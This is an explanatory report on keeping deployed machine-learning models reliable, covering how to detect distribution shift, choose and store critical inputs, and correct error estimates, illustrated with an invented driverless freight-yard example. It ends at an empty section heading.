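# Keeping critical inputs and detecting distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems

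## Why deployed models need maintenance, and the steps it takes

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Engineers collect inputs labeled with the right answers, a training procedure adjusts the function until its answers mostly match the labels, and a test on other examples from the same collection gives an error rate. That error rate holds in service only while new inputs resemble the collected ones, and over several years they tend to stop doing so as seasons change, lenses get scratched and sites are rebuilt. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of operational data and that of the reference data, usually the training or validation set. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, treats such shift as a planning assumption for any system with a long life in the field.

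Maintenance means noticing such changes and repairing the model before they do damage. One way to do this is to keep selected inputs in a buffer, test incoming data for shift, and use the stored cases to retrain the model and renew the evidence that it is safe. The buffer is a store of limited size that holds inputs seen in operation, with the model's outputs and the context.

This report uses a recurring example, with invented figures, of an imaginary freight yard where driverless vehicles move trailers between bays. Each vehicle has a camera and an obstacle detector, a model that classifies every frame as showing a clear path, a person in the path, or some other obstacle. Across the fleet, the detector processes 1,000,000 frames a day and misclassifies about 0.5% of them, or about 5,000 frames. Many of these errors are harmless because the next frame corrects them, but several in a row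 can be dangerous when a person is in the path.

Engineers had identified most of the problem by 2019. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for showing that a model is safe enough for its use, and sorts them by stage into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Under deployment, it explains that operational inputs can differ from training inputs because the training data was too narrow, the operator uses the system more widely than planned, a component that feeds the model fails, an adversary tampers with the inputs, or the surroundings change. The survey highlights changes that occur when people react to the model, as when yard staff learn that the vehicles always stop and begin to walk in front of them. It lists the timely detection of shift as an open challenge, especially for high-dimensional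 data such as camera images. Only two of the twelve deployment methods in its summary concerned updating a model. Ashmore and colleagues suspected that hardly any manufacturer yet had a large autonomous fleet to update.

### Three ways the data can change

Write x for an input, here a frame, and y for the right answer to it. The joint distribution P(x, y) states how often each pair of frame and answer occurs, and it splits in two ways:

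P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of frames, P(y|x) is the right answer for a given frame, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x|y) is how frames with a given answer look, such as frames with a person in them. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In winter, dark frames become more common in the yard, but a person at dusk is still a person. Suppose the detector errs on 0.4% of frames in good light and 1.4% in poor light, and poor light makes up a tenth of the year's frames. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 1.4% = 0.5%. In December, with half the frames in poor light, it is 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.4% = 0.9%, or 9,000 wrong frames a day from an unchanged model. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts that concentrate the stream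 on part of the familiar range from those that bring in new kinds of input. The extra dark frames are a shift of the first kind. Snow is the second kind if the training data had none, and the overall error rate can't then be calculated as above because the error rate on snow is unknown.

*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, if a canteen opens next to the yard, the share of frames with a pedestrian in the path might rise from 1% to 3%, though the pedestrians look the same as before. If the detector misses a person in 1% of such frames, the misses rise from 100 to 300 a day. The total number of wrong frames rises only from 5,000 to about 5,100, because the added pedestrian frames replace others on which the detector also sometimes erred. The overall error rate therefore moves from 0.50% to 0.51%, a change that anyone monitoring it would dismiss as unimportant.

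*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), so that the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the vehicles are allowed to drive over the yard's soft plastic lane dividers, and the people who labelled the training data marked the dividers as clear path. Then the operator replaces them with steel barriers of the same height and colour, which the vehicles must treat as obstacles. Frames almost identical to thousands in the training set now have the opposite label. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different model designs hold up over time, defines concept drift by this possibility. Concept drift is the hardest of the three to detect for a monitor that has only the images, because the images may hardly change.

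Real events usually involve more than one type of shift. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), new classes appeared in radio data and changed P(x); because they overlapped with the old classes, they also changed P(y|x). New barriers with a slightly different sheen would also change both. Distinguishing the types is still useful because it helps engineers choose a remedy. Adding dark frames to the training set helps the model handle winter. For the canteen, engineers can adjust the detector's decision threshold or the balance of its training data. With the barriers, part of the old training data has become misleading, and adding new frames without revisiting the old labels would leave the model with contradictory examples.

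Authors use the word "drift" in different senses. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) also uses it as the umbrella term but reserves "distributional shift" for a change in P(y|x) alone, which is close to the reverse of the usage in this report. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues use "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions, which may not match the true labels. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), researchers were already objecting to the lack of standard terms in 2012, and more terms have appeared since. A paper's formula is therefore a safer guide to its meaning than the term it uses. This report does follow the settled use of "drift detector" for a procedure that raises an alarm on any apparent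 change in a stream, whichever factor changed.

### Pace, harm and the single odd frame

Shifts also differ in pace. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data streams, calls a change abrupt if it happens in a single time step and gradual if old and new conditions coexist for a while. Installing steel barriers overnight is an abrupt change, while replacing the dividers with them bay by bay over two months is a gradual one. Dirt building up on the lenses is incremental in *CaDrift*'s terms, because it causes a slight change at every step. Each week's frames then look much like the last week's, and only a comparison with the original reference data reveals the change. Winter is a recurring change, which is a reason to keep last winter's frames through the summer.

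Most changes in the images do not matter. Someone repaints the loading sheds, every frame looks different, and the detector errs exactly as often as before. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error or risk above a stated limit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give this a precise form. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss under normal conditions and R̄ₜ the average of its expected losses over all time steps from the start of deployment up to t. The shift is harmful once

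R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. With R₀ = 0.5% and ε = 0.2 percentage points, the yard's limit is 0.7%, and December's 0.9% lies above it. But R̄ₜ is an average since deployment. After 180 days at 0.5%, the detector could run at 0.9% for another 180 days before the average crossed the limit, so an operator who cares about this winter will want to average over a recent period instead. The choice of loss matters at least as much. If every wrong frame counts the same, the canteen never registers; if a missed person counts a hundred times as much as a false stop, it does.

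Procedures that compare only the inputs cannot make this distinction, so they also react to benign shifts, which *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) identifies as their main weakness. Some failures, on the other hand, never show up as a detectable shift, according to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring.

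An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike the training data, such as a loose horse in the yard. The horse may fill a few dozen frames out of a million, far too few to move any statistic of the day's stream, but the detector is least reliable on those frames. The canteen is the opposite case, in which the stream shifts although no single frame is unusual. DataEval therefore provides separate tools for batches and for single inputs, neither of which is meant to be sufficient alone.

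### Once round the loop

Maintenance is a loop of nine steps. In the yard, software on the vehicles does the early steps, and people decide what to do after an alarm.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Each frame goes into short-term memory with the detector's output, time, place and model version | Vehicle software | Vehicle |
| Select | Triggers (rules or scores that decide whether to keep an input) pick out frames; a random draw adds ordinary ones | Vehicle software | Vehicle |
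| Store | Rare, uncertain or dangerous cases go to the critical buffer, the random draw to the random buffer | Vehicle software, then a server after upload | Both |
| Test | A drift detector compares the most recent frames, the window, with the reference sample | Server software, on data from the whole fleet | Server |
| Confirm | Labels for a sample of frames show whether errors have risen | Human labellers | Office |
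| Respond | The alarm leads to a decision: wait, repair, restrict the vehicles or retrain | Engineers and the safety manager | Office |
| Retrain | A new version learns from the old data and the stored cases | Engineers and training software | Server |
| Re-assess | The new version faces stored cases kept out of its training, and the safety case gets its update | Safety engineers | Office |
| Release | The new version goes out to the vehicles | Fleet operator | Vehicles |

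Selection happens on the vehicle because the volume of data is so large. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre for one research vehicle's sensors. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes the older practice as recording in bulk and sorting later on central servers. It proposes deciding on the vehicle, as the data arise, what is worth recording. This reduces storage and transmission, and useful frames reach the engineers sooner. However, a discarded frame cannot be recovered, even if the recording trigger was badly chosen.

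One pass through the maintenance loop takes days at best, so the vehicle also needs a faster defence of its own against immediate danger. The architecture that Aslam and colleagues propose combines the two. One on-board monitor compares several perception models and excludes any whose output deviates too far from the rest. Another looks for objects absent from the training data and, on finding one, switches to a simpler, non-learned detector that fits geometric shapes to laser-scanner points. Human operators in a remote control centre take over what the vehicle cannot resolve. Whenever either monitor raises a flag, the vehicle also starts recording data for retraining.

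Labels usually arrive late or never because someone has to look at each image from the yard and record what was in the path. At 30 seconds an image, labeling a single day's output would take more than 8,000 hours. A collision or an emergency stop reveals an error without labeling, but most errors leave no noticeable trace. Monitoring therefore relies on substitutes for labels. In a review of 136 papers, Naveed and colleagues describe shifts in the inputs and in the predictions as the common substitutes.

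Engineers need to diagnose an alarm before deciding whether to retrain the model, because the same alert can have causes that require different responses. Leest and colleagues give the example of a web shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format upstream and corrupted the input, in which case retraining would fit the model to corrupt data.

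A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The yard's safety case might claim that the vehicles will not run into people, and support that claim with others about braking distance, speed limits and the detector's miss rate, each with its test results. Shift can undermine this argument even if nobody changes the system, because the miss rate was measured on last year's frames. Retraining also undermines it, because the miss rate was measured on the old model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that certification based on a snapshot before deployment suits these systems poorly, and calls for every claim to be tied to the assumptions under which its evidence holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, that the argument in force should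 never be invalid after deployment. For early warning, it uses safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds.

The order of the last steps therefore matters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists an impact assessment, renewed verification and an updated safety case among the duties for any change to a deployed system. In the yard, all of these come before release. The release can be gradual, an option Ashmore and colleagues mention for fleets because it lets the operator measure an update's effect before every vehicle has it. After the release, the operator also needs to replace the reference sample, or the drift detector will keep raising alarms about winter conditions that the model has already been trained on.

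## Choosing which inputs to keep

One full-time labeller in the yard, spending 30 seconds on each image, can label about 1,000 frames a day. The fleet records about a thousand times that many, so someone has to choose which frames to label.

A random sample is the simplest choice and the right one for measuring the detector's error rate, because it resembles ordinary operation. But it collects dangerous situations slowly. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked trailer in 20 of the day's million frames. A random sample of a thousand contains 0.02 such frames on average, so a year of daily labelling yields about seven.

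Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put this in mathematical form. Training changes a network's parameters step by step, and each step follows a gradient, the direction of improvement, which the software estimates as an average over examples. Let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and assume that ordinary examples contribute zero to the gradient on average. The software can then average over everything, or it can set the contributions of ordinary examples to zero first. Both estimates are right on average, but they scatter by very different amounts:

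Var(all examples) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(critical examples only)

With ρ at one in a million, averaging over all examples gives at least a million times the variance of averaging over only the critical ones. The inequality also requires ordinary examples to contribute about as much as critical ones, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training. In the yard, the increase in variance is smaller because the detector still errs on ordinary frames and training on them helps. Selecting inputs also doesn't make rare events happen more often. A fleet as safe as human drivers covers about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. Liu and Feng count near misses as critical examples too, because training needs both cases where the vehicle avoided the collision and cases where it didn't.

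### Kinds of trigger

Reis and colleagues divide triggers into those that examine only the incoming data and those that compare it with an existing dataset. The first kind returns yes or no, and can be a rule on raw signals, a semantic condition on what the image shows, or a check for a gap between expected and observed behaviour. The second kind returns a score, typically for how unfamiliar the input is or how uncertain the model is about it. The yard could use all of these triggers.

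| Trigger | Example in the yard | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on raw signals | The vehicle brakes harder than a set limit | Errors that cause no braking |
| Semantic condition | The frame contains a bicycle, or matches the text "person carrying a ladder" | Anything that nobody thought to describe |
| Error or disagreement | A remote operator takes over, or a second model gives a different answer | Errors that nobody notices and both models share |
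| Uncertainty | The detector gives "person" 45% and "clear path" 40% | Errors made with high confidence |
| Unfamiliarity | The first snow of the year | Wrong answers on familiar-looking frames |

Together, the triggers form a collection strategy F, a function that turns the data stream up to time T, written S_T, into a dataset. Reis and colleagues rate a strategy by Q(F(S_T), P), where Q measures how strongly the dataset has a property P. The properties that selection can affect are relevance to the task, balance, diversity, and similarity among samples, which should stay low. These are properties of the whole dataset, so a thousand frames of hard braking may each look worth keeping and still make a poor training set if 900 of them show the same speed bump. Reis and colleagues name some candidate formulas for Q but have yet to compare them.

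Disagreement between models is a useful trigger because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the error. Shadow mode, in which a new model runs on live inputs, is an easy way to detect it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training control software by trial and reward, describes the new model as logging what it would have done while the production controller stays in charge. If the two models classify a frame differently, at least one of them is wrong, and the vehicle keeps the frame. Suppose the old and new detectors each misclassify 5,000 frames a day and make the same mistake on 3,000 of them. The trigger keeps the 4,000 frames that only one detector gets wrong, but misses the 3,000 on which both make the same mistake.

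Some evidence suggests that live inputs expose faults that staged tests don't. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes experiments with software upgrades for agents that control a robot body. Per random seed, shadow running revealed 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that tests in an isolated environment had missed.

In *FrameScope*, Zhu and Yoon (2025) tested how well several simple triggers choose training data from recorded driving. They started with a small object detector trained on one driving dataset and fed it 180 dashcam videos from another, in six phases. In separate runs, they ordered the videos from easy to hard by type of place, time of day or weather. In each phase, a selection rule picked 10% of about 6,000 frames, a larger detector labeled those frames, and the small detector trained on them. The scores below are average precision for detecting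 cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Place changes | Time of day changes | Weather changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| Frames with the most objects | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.491 |
| Frames where objects appear or vanish | 0.504 | 0.469 | 0.509 |
| FrameScope | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.519 |

The rule based on objects appearing or vanishing helped when the vehicle moved to new kinds of places, but did no better than random selection when the light changed. Zhu and Yoon attribute this to gradual dimming triggering too few events. Their own score combines an estimate of how much the model would gain from a frame with a measure of how well the frame matches the conditions the model has to handle, and gives extra weight to moments when the scene changes quickly. The score is computed on the vehicle, so each phase needed an upload of 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 15.5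 for rules that run in the cloud. The gains were modest and cover only one class of object. Training also treated the larger detector's mistakes as correct labels.

A fixed trigger has a further weakness, which Reis and colleagues call an inability to account for redundancy. It fires as readily on the ten-thousandth example of a situation as on the first. This applies even to scores of unfamiliarity if the comparison is always with the original training set, so that snow still counts as new in March. They propose to close the loop. The vehicle holds a summary θ̂ of what the collected dataset already contains and a target θ* for what it should contain, and values each new frame by

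ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z)

where z is a list of numbers describing the frame and V estimates how far keeping it would narrow the gap between θ̂ and θ*. The software updates θ̂ as it goes. If the target calls for 5,000 snow frames, the value of another one falls towards zero as the count approaches 5,000. The scheme still awaits validation in real driving. It also relies on a person to write the target, which can only list conditions that the person has thought of.

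### Weak points known and unknown

*Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud* (Chinchali, Pergament et al., 2020) already centered on the difference between weak points that engineers know about and those they don't. A known weak point is a kind of input on which the model is known to err, such as a construction site, so engineers can describe it and search for more examples. An unknown weak point is a kind of input that nobody has anticipated. The study addressed known weak points and left unknown ones to future work.

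The HarvestNet sampler starts with a few example images of the target. The robot already runs a network on each frame for its ordinary task, which produces a confidence score for the target class and an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar images. The sampler stores a frame if the confidence exceeds a threshold or, in a variant for faces, if the embedding is close enough to those of the examples. The sampling decision itself takes about 0.3 milliseconds. At the end of the day, the robot uploads its small store of frames and people label them. A server then retrains the network and recalculates the threshold for the next day.

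Chinchali and colleagues recorded 346,788 frames over three months with a phone on a car's dashboard, and looked for construction sites and self-driving vans. They also tested face recognition on video of volunteers. HarvestNet's final models were 1.05 to 2.58 times as accurate as those trained with simpler samplers, including random selection and a version of HarvestNet without the daily adjustment. On construction sites, the hardest task because the scenes changed daily, HarvestNet reached 87% of the accuracy of a hypothetical sampler that recognises every target without error. HarvestNet used 18 to 34% of the available images, which cut the costs of storage, labelling and computing by 65.7 to 81.3% because those costs were proportional to the number of images.

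In the study, models trained on public web pictures instead of field data, with fewer than 200 pictures available per target, had an accuracy of 41.6% on the vans and 0% on construction sites. The public pictures were mostly clear close-ups, whereas targets on real roads can be partly hidden. But field data are expensive to label. For ten cars with full sensor sets, drawing boxes around objects in just 1% of the video would cost an estimated $95,000 a month at 2019 prices, three times as much as storing all the data. Labelling was the scarce resource then, and the yard's figure of a thousand frames a day is based on the assumption that it still is.

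HarvestNet's threshold selects frames that the network already partly recognises as the target. The method fails when it starts with too few examples, as Chinchali and colleagues acknowledge. To find weaknesses that aren't known in advance, they suggested storing frames with high entropy, meaning that the network spreads its confidence over several answers.

### Why the most uncertain frames are near-duplicates

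Ranking video frames by uncertainty and keeping the top thousand can select many near-duplicates. Suppose a yard vehicle waits for two minutes in front of a trailer wrapped in reflective foil, and its camera records five frames a second. That makes 600 almost identical frames, each with almost the same high uncertainty. Two such waits produce enough frames to fill the top thousand and take up the labeller's day.

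This happens because the score depends only on the frame and the current model. Labelling one foil frame would make the other 599 much less informative, but the model doesn't change until the next retraining, so all 600 keep their high rank. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) identifies this lack of diversity as the main drawback of selecting by uncertainty.

Recent results on driving data show how much it can cost. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, began with a driving model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and let several methods choose more from a pool of 31,539. They scored the retrained models out of 100 on nine measures, including collisions, progress and comfort. The initial model scored 72.0. With 4,000 added clips the scores were:

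| How the method chose the clips | Score |
|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 73.5 |
| Random | 80.4 |
| Most diverse | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC, the method they propose | 84.3 |

Selecting clips by uncertainty wasted most of the labelling effort. Many of the selected clips were probably redundant, since selecting for diversity worked so well. Some clips may also have been uncertain because several routes were equally good, which more training can't resolve. On a pool that curators had already filled with demanding situations, the gap between uncertainty-based and random selection shrank to less than a point.

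MOSAIC groups the clips, for example by city, and uses small pilot runs to estimate how much n clips from group i would raise the score, modelled as a_i(1 − e^(−n/τ_i)), where a_i is the most the group can contribute and τ_i sets how quickly its gains level off. It then repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest estimated gain. In the test, it drew first from Boston and Singapore, then from Pittsburgh once their gains had fallen, and from Las Vegas only after about 2,500 clips, when gains from the other three cities were levelling off. The method assumes that the pool is already on a server, so it is better suited to choosing among uploaded frames than to choosing frames on the vehicle.

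A vehicle can remove the most obvious duplicates by keeping only frames that are some time apart. *PersonaDrive* (2026), a study of simulated driving agents, used recordings with frames 0.25 seconds apart and kept only every fifth, because neighbouring frames had almost the same scene and controls. Spacing would reduce the number of frames kept from the two-minute wait in the yard. It wouldn't help when the same foil-wrapped trailer is back the next day, because the vehicle can detect that repetition only by comparing the frames' content.

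### Choosing a set instead of single frames

Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues worked out such a comparison for satellites in *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (2022). Their model estimates a spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. A small satellite has little storage and only short periods of radio contact, so their algorithm, DS-SCOD, chooses images as a set to avoid sending many of the same thing.

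It builds on an estimate of uncertainty. Training settles on one set of weights, w*, but other weights would fit the training images nearly as well. The Laplace approximation describes these alternatives by a bell-shaped distribution centred on w*, with covariance

Σ* = (H + I/ε²)⁻¹

where H measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from w*, I is the identity matrix, and ε is the assumed spread of the weights before training. Weights that the training data determine closely have little spread, and the others can vary widely. The uncertainty of a new image is the average change in the model's output when the weights vary according to Σ*. It is large if the output depends on weights that the training images left loose.

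Ranking images by this number alone would run into the problem of duplicates again. DS-SCOD therefore also records which weights each image bears on. For image i it calculates the Jacobian J_i, a table of how the output would move if each weight moved slightly, and scales it by F_i, which is larger the more precise the model's output is:

L_i = F_i^(1/2) J_i

L_i stands for the belief update from image i, that is, how a label for the image would change what is known about the weights. The similarity of two images is the inner product of their updates, K_ij = ⟨L_i, L_j⟩. It is large if both labels would shift the same weights in the same way, and near zero if they concern different weights. (Σ* doesn't appear in K. The two calculations share the Jacobians.)

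The last step is to find a few images whose combined update is close to that of the whole batch. The algorithm gives each image a weight c_i ≥ 0 and minimises

(1 − c)ᵀ K (1 − c), with Σ c_i‖L_i‖ = Σ‖L_i‖

This is the squared distance between the sum of all updates and the weighted sum of the chosen updates. The solver picks one image per step, so k steps select at most k images, and those with a positive weight are sent for labelling.

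In a made-up batch of three images, two are near-identical views with the Earth behind the satellite, each with update (3, 0), and the third has a lens flare, with update (0, 2). The target is the sum of the updates, (6, 2). Choosing the two largest updates selects both Earth images, and the constraint then makes their weighted sum (8, 0), which is a squared distance of 8 from the target. Choosing one Earth image with weight 2, to represent both, and the flare image with weight 1 gives exactly (6, 2), a distance of zero.

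Banerjee and colleagues trained the pose model on 300 simulated images with empty space in the background. They then tested it on 100 batches of 20 images with a mixture of space backgrounds, Earth backgrounds and lens flares, and up to 10% of the pixels failed as the test went on. After each batch, the model trained on the images that the selection algorithm had picked for labelling. With about half the images labelled, the DS-SCOD algorithm achieved nearly all of the improvement that labelling every image gave. When given a larger labelling budget, it did not use all of it and never labelled more than about 60% of the images. In a separate run with only space backgrounds, labelling made almost no difference under any method because the model had already learned to handle such images.

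Picking the most uncertain images came second in this test, ahead of random selection, but last in the driving study. This may be because the test's batches were random mixtures of separate images, which contained fewer near-duplicates than a video stream does.

The evidence is narrower than the headline figure suggests, because the test used simulated images and a single task. Labels also arrived immediately, whereas a real operator waits for them while the inputs keep changing. Banerjee and colleagues list delayed labels as future work. For the yard, the labelling budget is a bigger obstacle. Labelling half the frames would mean 500,000 a day, and even the smallest budget tested, 5%, is fifty times what the labeller can do. The yard can still use the principle of choosing frames as a set, after triggers that need little compute have cut the million daily frames to a few thousand.

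### Errors that set off no trigger

Uncertainty scores work only to the extent that errors come with low confidence, and many errors don't. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls wrong answers with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and argues that methods designed for uncertain cases can't discover them, because confidence scores generally carry no information about where these errors are. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats. Someone who checks only the classifier's least confident answers may never find these errors.

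An input's unfamiliarity score is only a partial guide to whether to keep it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that some data unlike the training set are harmless and some data very similar to it are dangerous.

Nearly every trigger in the table fails to fire on the yard's steel barriers, which replaced soft lane dividers that the vehicles were allowed to drive over. The barriers look like the old dividers, so the frames aren't novel. The detector outputs "clear path" with 99% confidence, so the vehicle doesn't brake, and a second model trained on the same labels gives the same output. Unless a remote operator steps in, the first trigger to fire is the one that detects the collision.

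The objection is therefore right about triggers that depend on the model's own output. It doesn't apply to triggers that use something outside the model, such as an operator's takeover or a collision, but those fire late and only when an error has consequences. The remedy is to label some randomly chosen frames as well. If the labeller spends half of each day on 500 random frames, and the barriers appear in 2% of all frames, the sample will contain about ten barrier frames a day. A labeller who knows the new rule will notice the mismatch within a day or two. The random frames have to stay separate from the triggered ones, because errors are far more common in triggered frames and any estimate for the whole fleet must correct for that.

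Random labelling finds frequent confident errors but is slow to find rare ones. If an error occurs in only 20 frames a day, a daily sample of 500 contains one about every hundred days. People can search for these rarer errors deliberately. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) recounts earlier work in which researchers asked people to find confident errors in a game-like setting, and the errors followed patterns. It also describes an approach in which software approximates a model's confident answers with readable rules, and crowdworkers look for examples that contradict them. The 2018 work on overconfidence suggests looking for places where the error rate is higher than the confidence scores imply. If a detector classifies 1,000 frames from one loading bay with 99% confidence, about ten should be wrong, so if a check finds 60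 errors, something about that bay misleads the detector.

When errors follow a pattern, a few examples are enough to identify a weak point, and a search like HarvestNet's can then collect more. Some errors will still be missed, but labelling random frames lets the operator estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If a year of random labelling covers 182,500 frames and finds no example of a certain error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error affects fewer than about 3/182,500 of frames. In a fleet that records a million frames a day, the error could still affect up to about 16 frames a day.

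## Storing the kept inputs within a fixed limit

A set of stored frames that suits one purpose tends to be wrong for another, so the yard needs three stores. The *sliding window* holds the most recent inputs, which a drift detector compares with the reference sample. It has to represent current operation, so the software deletes old frames from it however interesting they are. The window doesn't need the images themselves. If the software saves only the detector's output and an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers, each frame takes about 2 kilobytes and a full day about 2 gigabytes. (How much time the window should cover depends on the test.)

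The *random buffer* holds a random sample of all inputs over a longer period, for estimating the error rate. The *critical buffer* holds the inputs the triggers pick out, for retraining and for testing new versions.

Merging the stores would spoil all three uses. A drift detector fed from the critical buffer would compare hard frames with the ordinary frames in the reference sample and raise an alarm on its first day. It would raise another whenever an engineer changed the threshold for hard braking, even if nothing in the yard had changed. A model retrained only from the random buffer would get almost no examples of people stepping out from behind trailers.

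### What to record with each frame

| Record | Why the yard needs it |
|---|---|
| Time and vehicle | To delete by age, and to trace a fault to one dirty lens |
| Model version | To avoid mixing the error rates of two versions |
| Output and confidence score | To compare with the label when it arrives |
| Context: place, speed, weather, any operator takeover | To find the conditions in which errors cluster |
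| Reason kept: the random draw, or which trigger at which threshold | To separate a change in the yard from a change in the triggers |
| Inclusion probability | To correct estimates for the selection |

Legal duties to keep logs may add to this list. Engineers can recover some items later, for example by rerunning an archived model on a stored image. The inclusion probability, the chance that a given input ends up in the buffer, is much harder to reconstruct once someone has changed the triggers. If a frame can enter by several routes, the software should record the chance that it enters by at least one of them.

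### Correcting an error rate for selection

Suppose that on one day (the figures are again invented) 2,000 of the yard's million frames set off a trigger, and the vehicles keep them all. A random draw also keeps each frame with probability 0.001, which picks about 1,000 frames, including 2 that had already set off a trigger. The store then holds 2,998 different frames, 998 of them from the 998,000 that set off no trigger. After three days, the labeller has found 300 errors among the triggered frames and 5 among the others.

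The raw error rate of the store is 305/2,998, or about 10%. This is some twenty times too high, because the triggers favour frames on which the detector errs. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each error as 1/π, where π is the frame's inclusion probability:

300 × 1/1 + 5 × 1/0.001 = 300 + 5,000 = 5,300 errors

That is 0.53% of a million frames. The method is right on average because each erroneous frame has probability π of being stored and counts as 1/π if it is, so its expected contribution is 1. The method fails for frames with π = 0, so the random draw has to give every frame a chance of being stored, including those from corners of the yard with poor radio contact.

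About 5,000 of the estimated 5,300 errors never set off a trigger, but that figure is based on only five observed errors, each of which adds about a thousand to the estimate. With 5 errors in 998 frames, an exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate among untriggered frames is about 0.16% to 1.17%, or 1,600 to 11,600 errors. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. That range includes the yard's 0.7% limit for harmful shift, so one day's sample isn't enough to tell whether the detector has crossed it. If the labeller checks 500 random frames a day for 40 days and finds 100 errors, the interval narrows to about 0.41% to 0.61%, provided the true rate has stayed the same.

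The miss rate for people is harder to estimate. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) distinguishes two ways of stating it. The first counts every image without a person as handled correctly. If people are in the path in 1% of frames, a yard detector that misses all of them is still 99% correct by this measure. The second uses only images with a person, so the estimate is very noisy when there are few of them, and a random sample of 1,000 frames contains about ten.

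The yard can get more such frames by keeping them with a higher, known probability below 1. For example, it could keep 5% of the frames in which a second sensor detects movement and give each a weight of 20. The general draw would still cover frames of people whom the second sensor missed.

### Rules for deleting frames

Once a store is full, each new frame must replace an existing one. *First in, first out* deletes the oldest frame. This rule is right for the window, but in the critical buffer it lets one busy period displace everything else. If snow sets off the triggers 50,000 times a week and the buffer holds 100,000 frames, two weeks of snow will remove every summer frame, and the snow frames will also be gone by next winter.

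*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) limits the damage with separate queues: a long one for the most common class, a short one for each rare class and another for inputs that look new. Frames of a common class then can't displace rare ones. However, the method sorts inputs by the model's own predictions, without labels. In the yard, it would put the steel barriers in the "clear path" queue, and they would soon leave it along with thousands of ordinary frames.

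*Reservoir sampling* keeps a random sample of n frames from a stream of unknown length. The software stores the first n frames. After that, it stores the t-th frame with probability n/t, replacing a stored frame chosen at random. Each of the t frames so far is then in the store with probability n/t.

The proof goes step by step. After the first n frames the claim holds, because all of them are in the store and n/n = 1. Suppose it holds after t frames. Frame t + 1 enters with probability n/(t + 1), as the claim requires. It displaces any particular stored frame with probability n/(t + 1) × 1/n = 1/(t + 1), so a stored frame survives with probability t/(t + 1). An earlier frame is therefore still there with probability

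n/t × t/(t + 1) = n/(t + 1)

and the claim holds after t + 1 frames as well. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) describes the result as equivalent to drawing a fresh random sample from the whole history at every step. *Age of Learning* (2026), a study of training on data streams, applies the rule with as many as 500,000 places.

A reservoir's inclusion probability falls as the stream gets longer, so the weights have to use the current n/t, not its value when the frame entered. If vehicles keep separate reservoirs of equal size, the server must also calculate n/t for each vehicle, because a frame from a busy vehicle is less likely to be kept than one from an idle vehicle.

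A reservoir samples the whole history, so it contains little information about the present. After a year, the last seven days make up only about 2% of it. Starting a new reservoir each month fixes this but leaves fewer places per month. The shortage of rare cases is harder to fix. At 20 frames a day, people stepping out from behind trailers account for 7,300 of a year's 365 million frames, and a reservoir of 100,000 places would hold about two of them. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) reported the same weakness on handwritten digits with a 300-image store. When some tasks had far fewer examples than others, reservoir sampling led to very low accuracy on them, and selection rules designed for diversity improved average accuracy by up to 15%.

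### Quotas and near-duplicates

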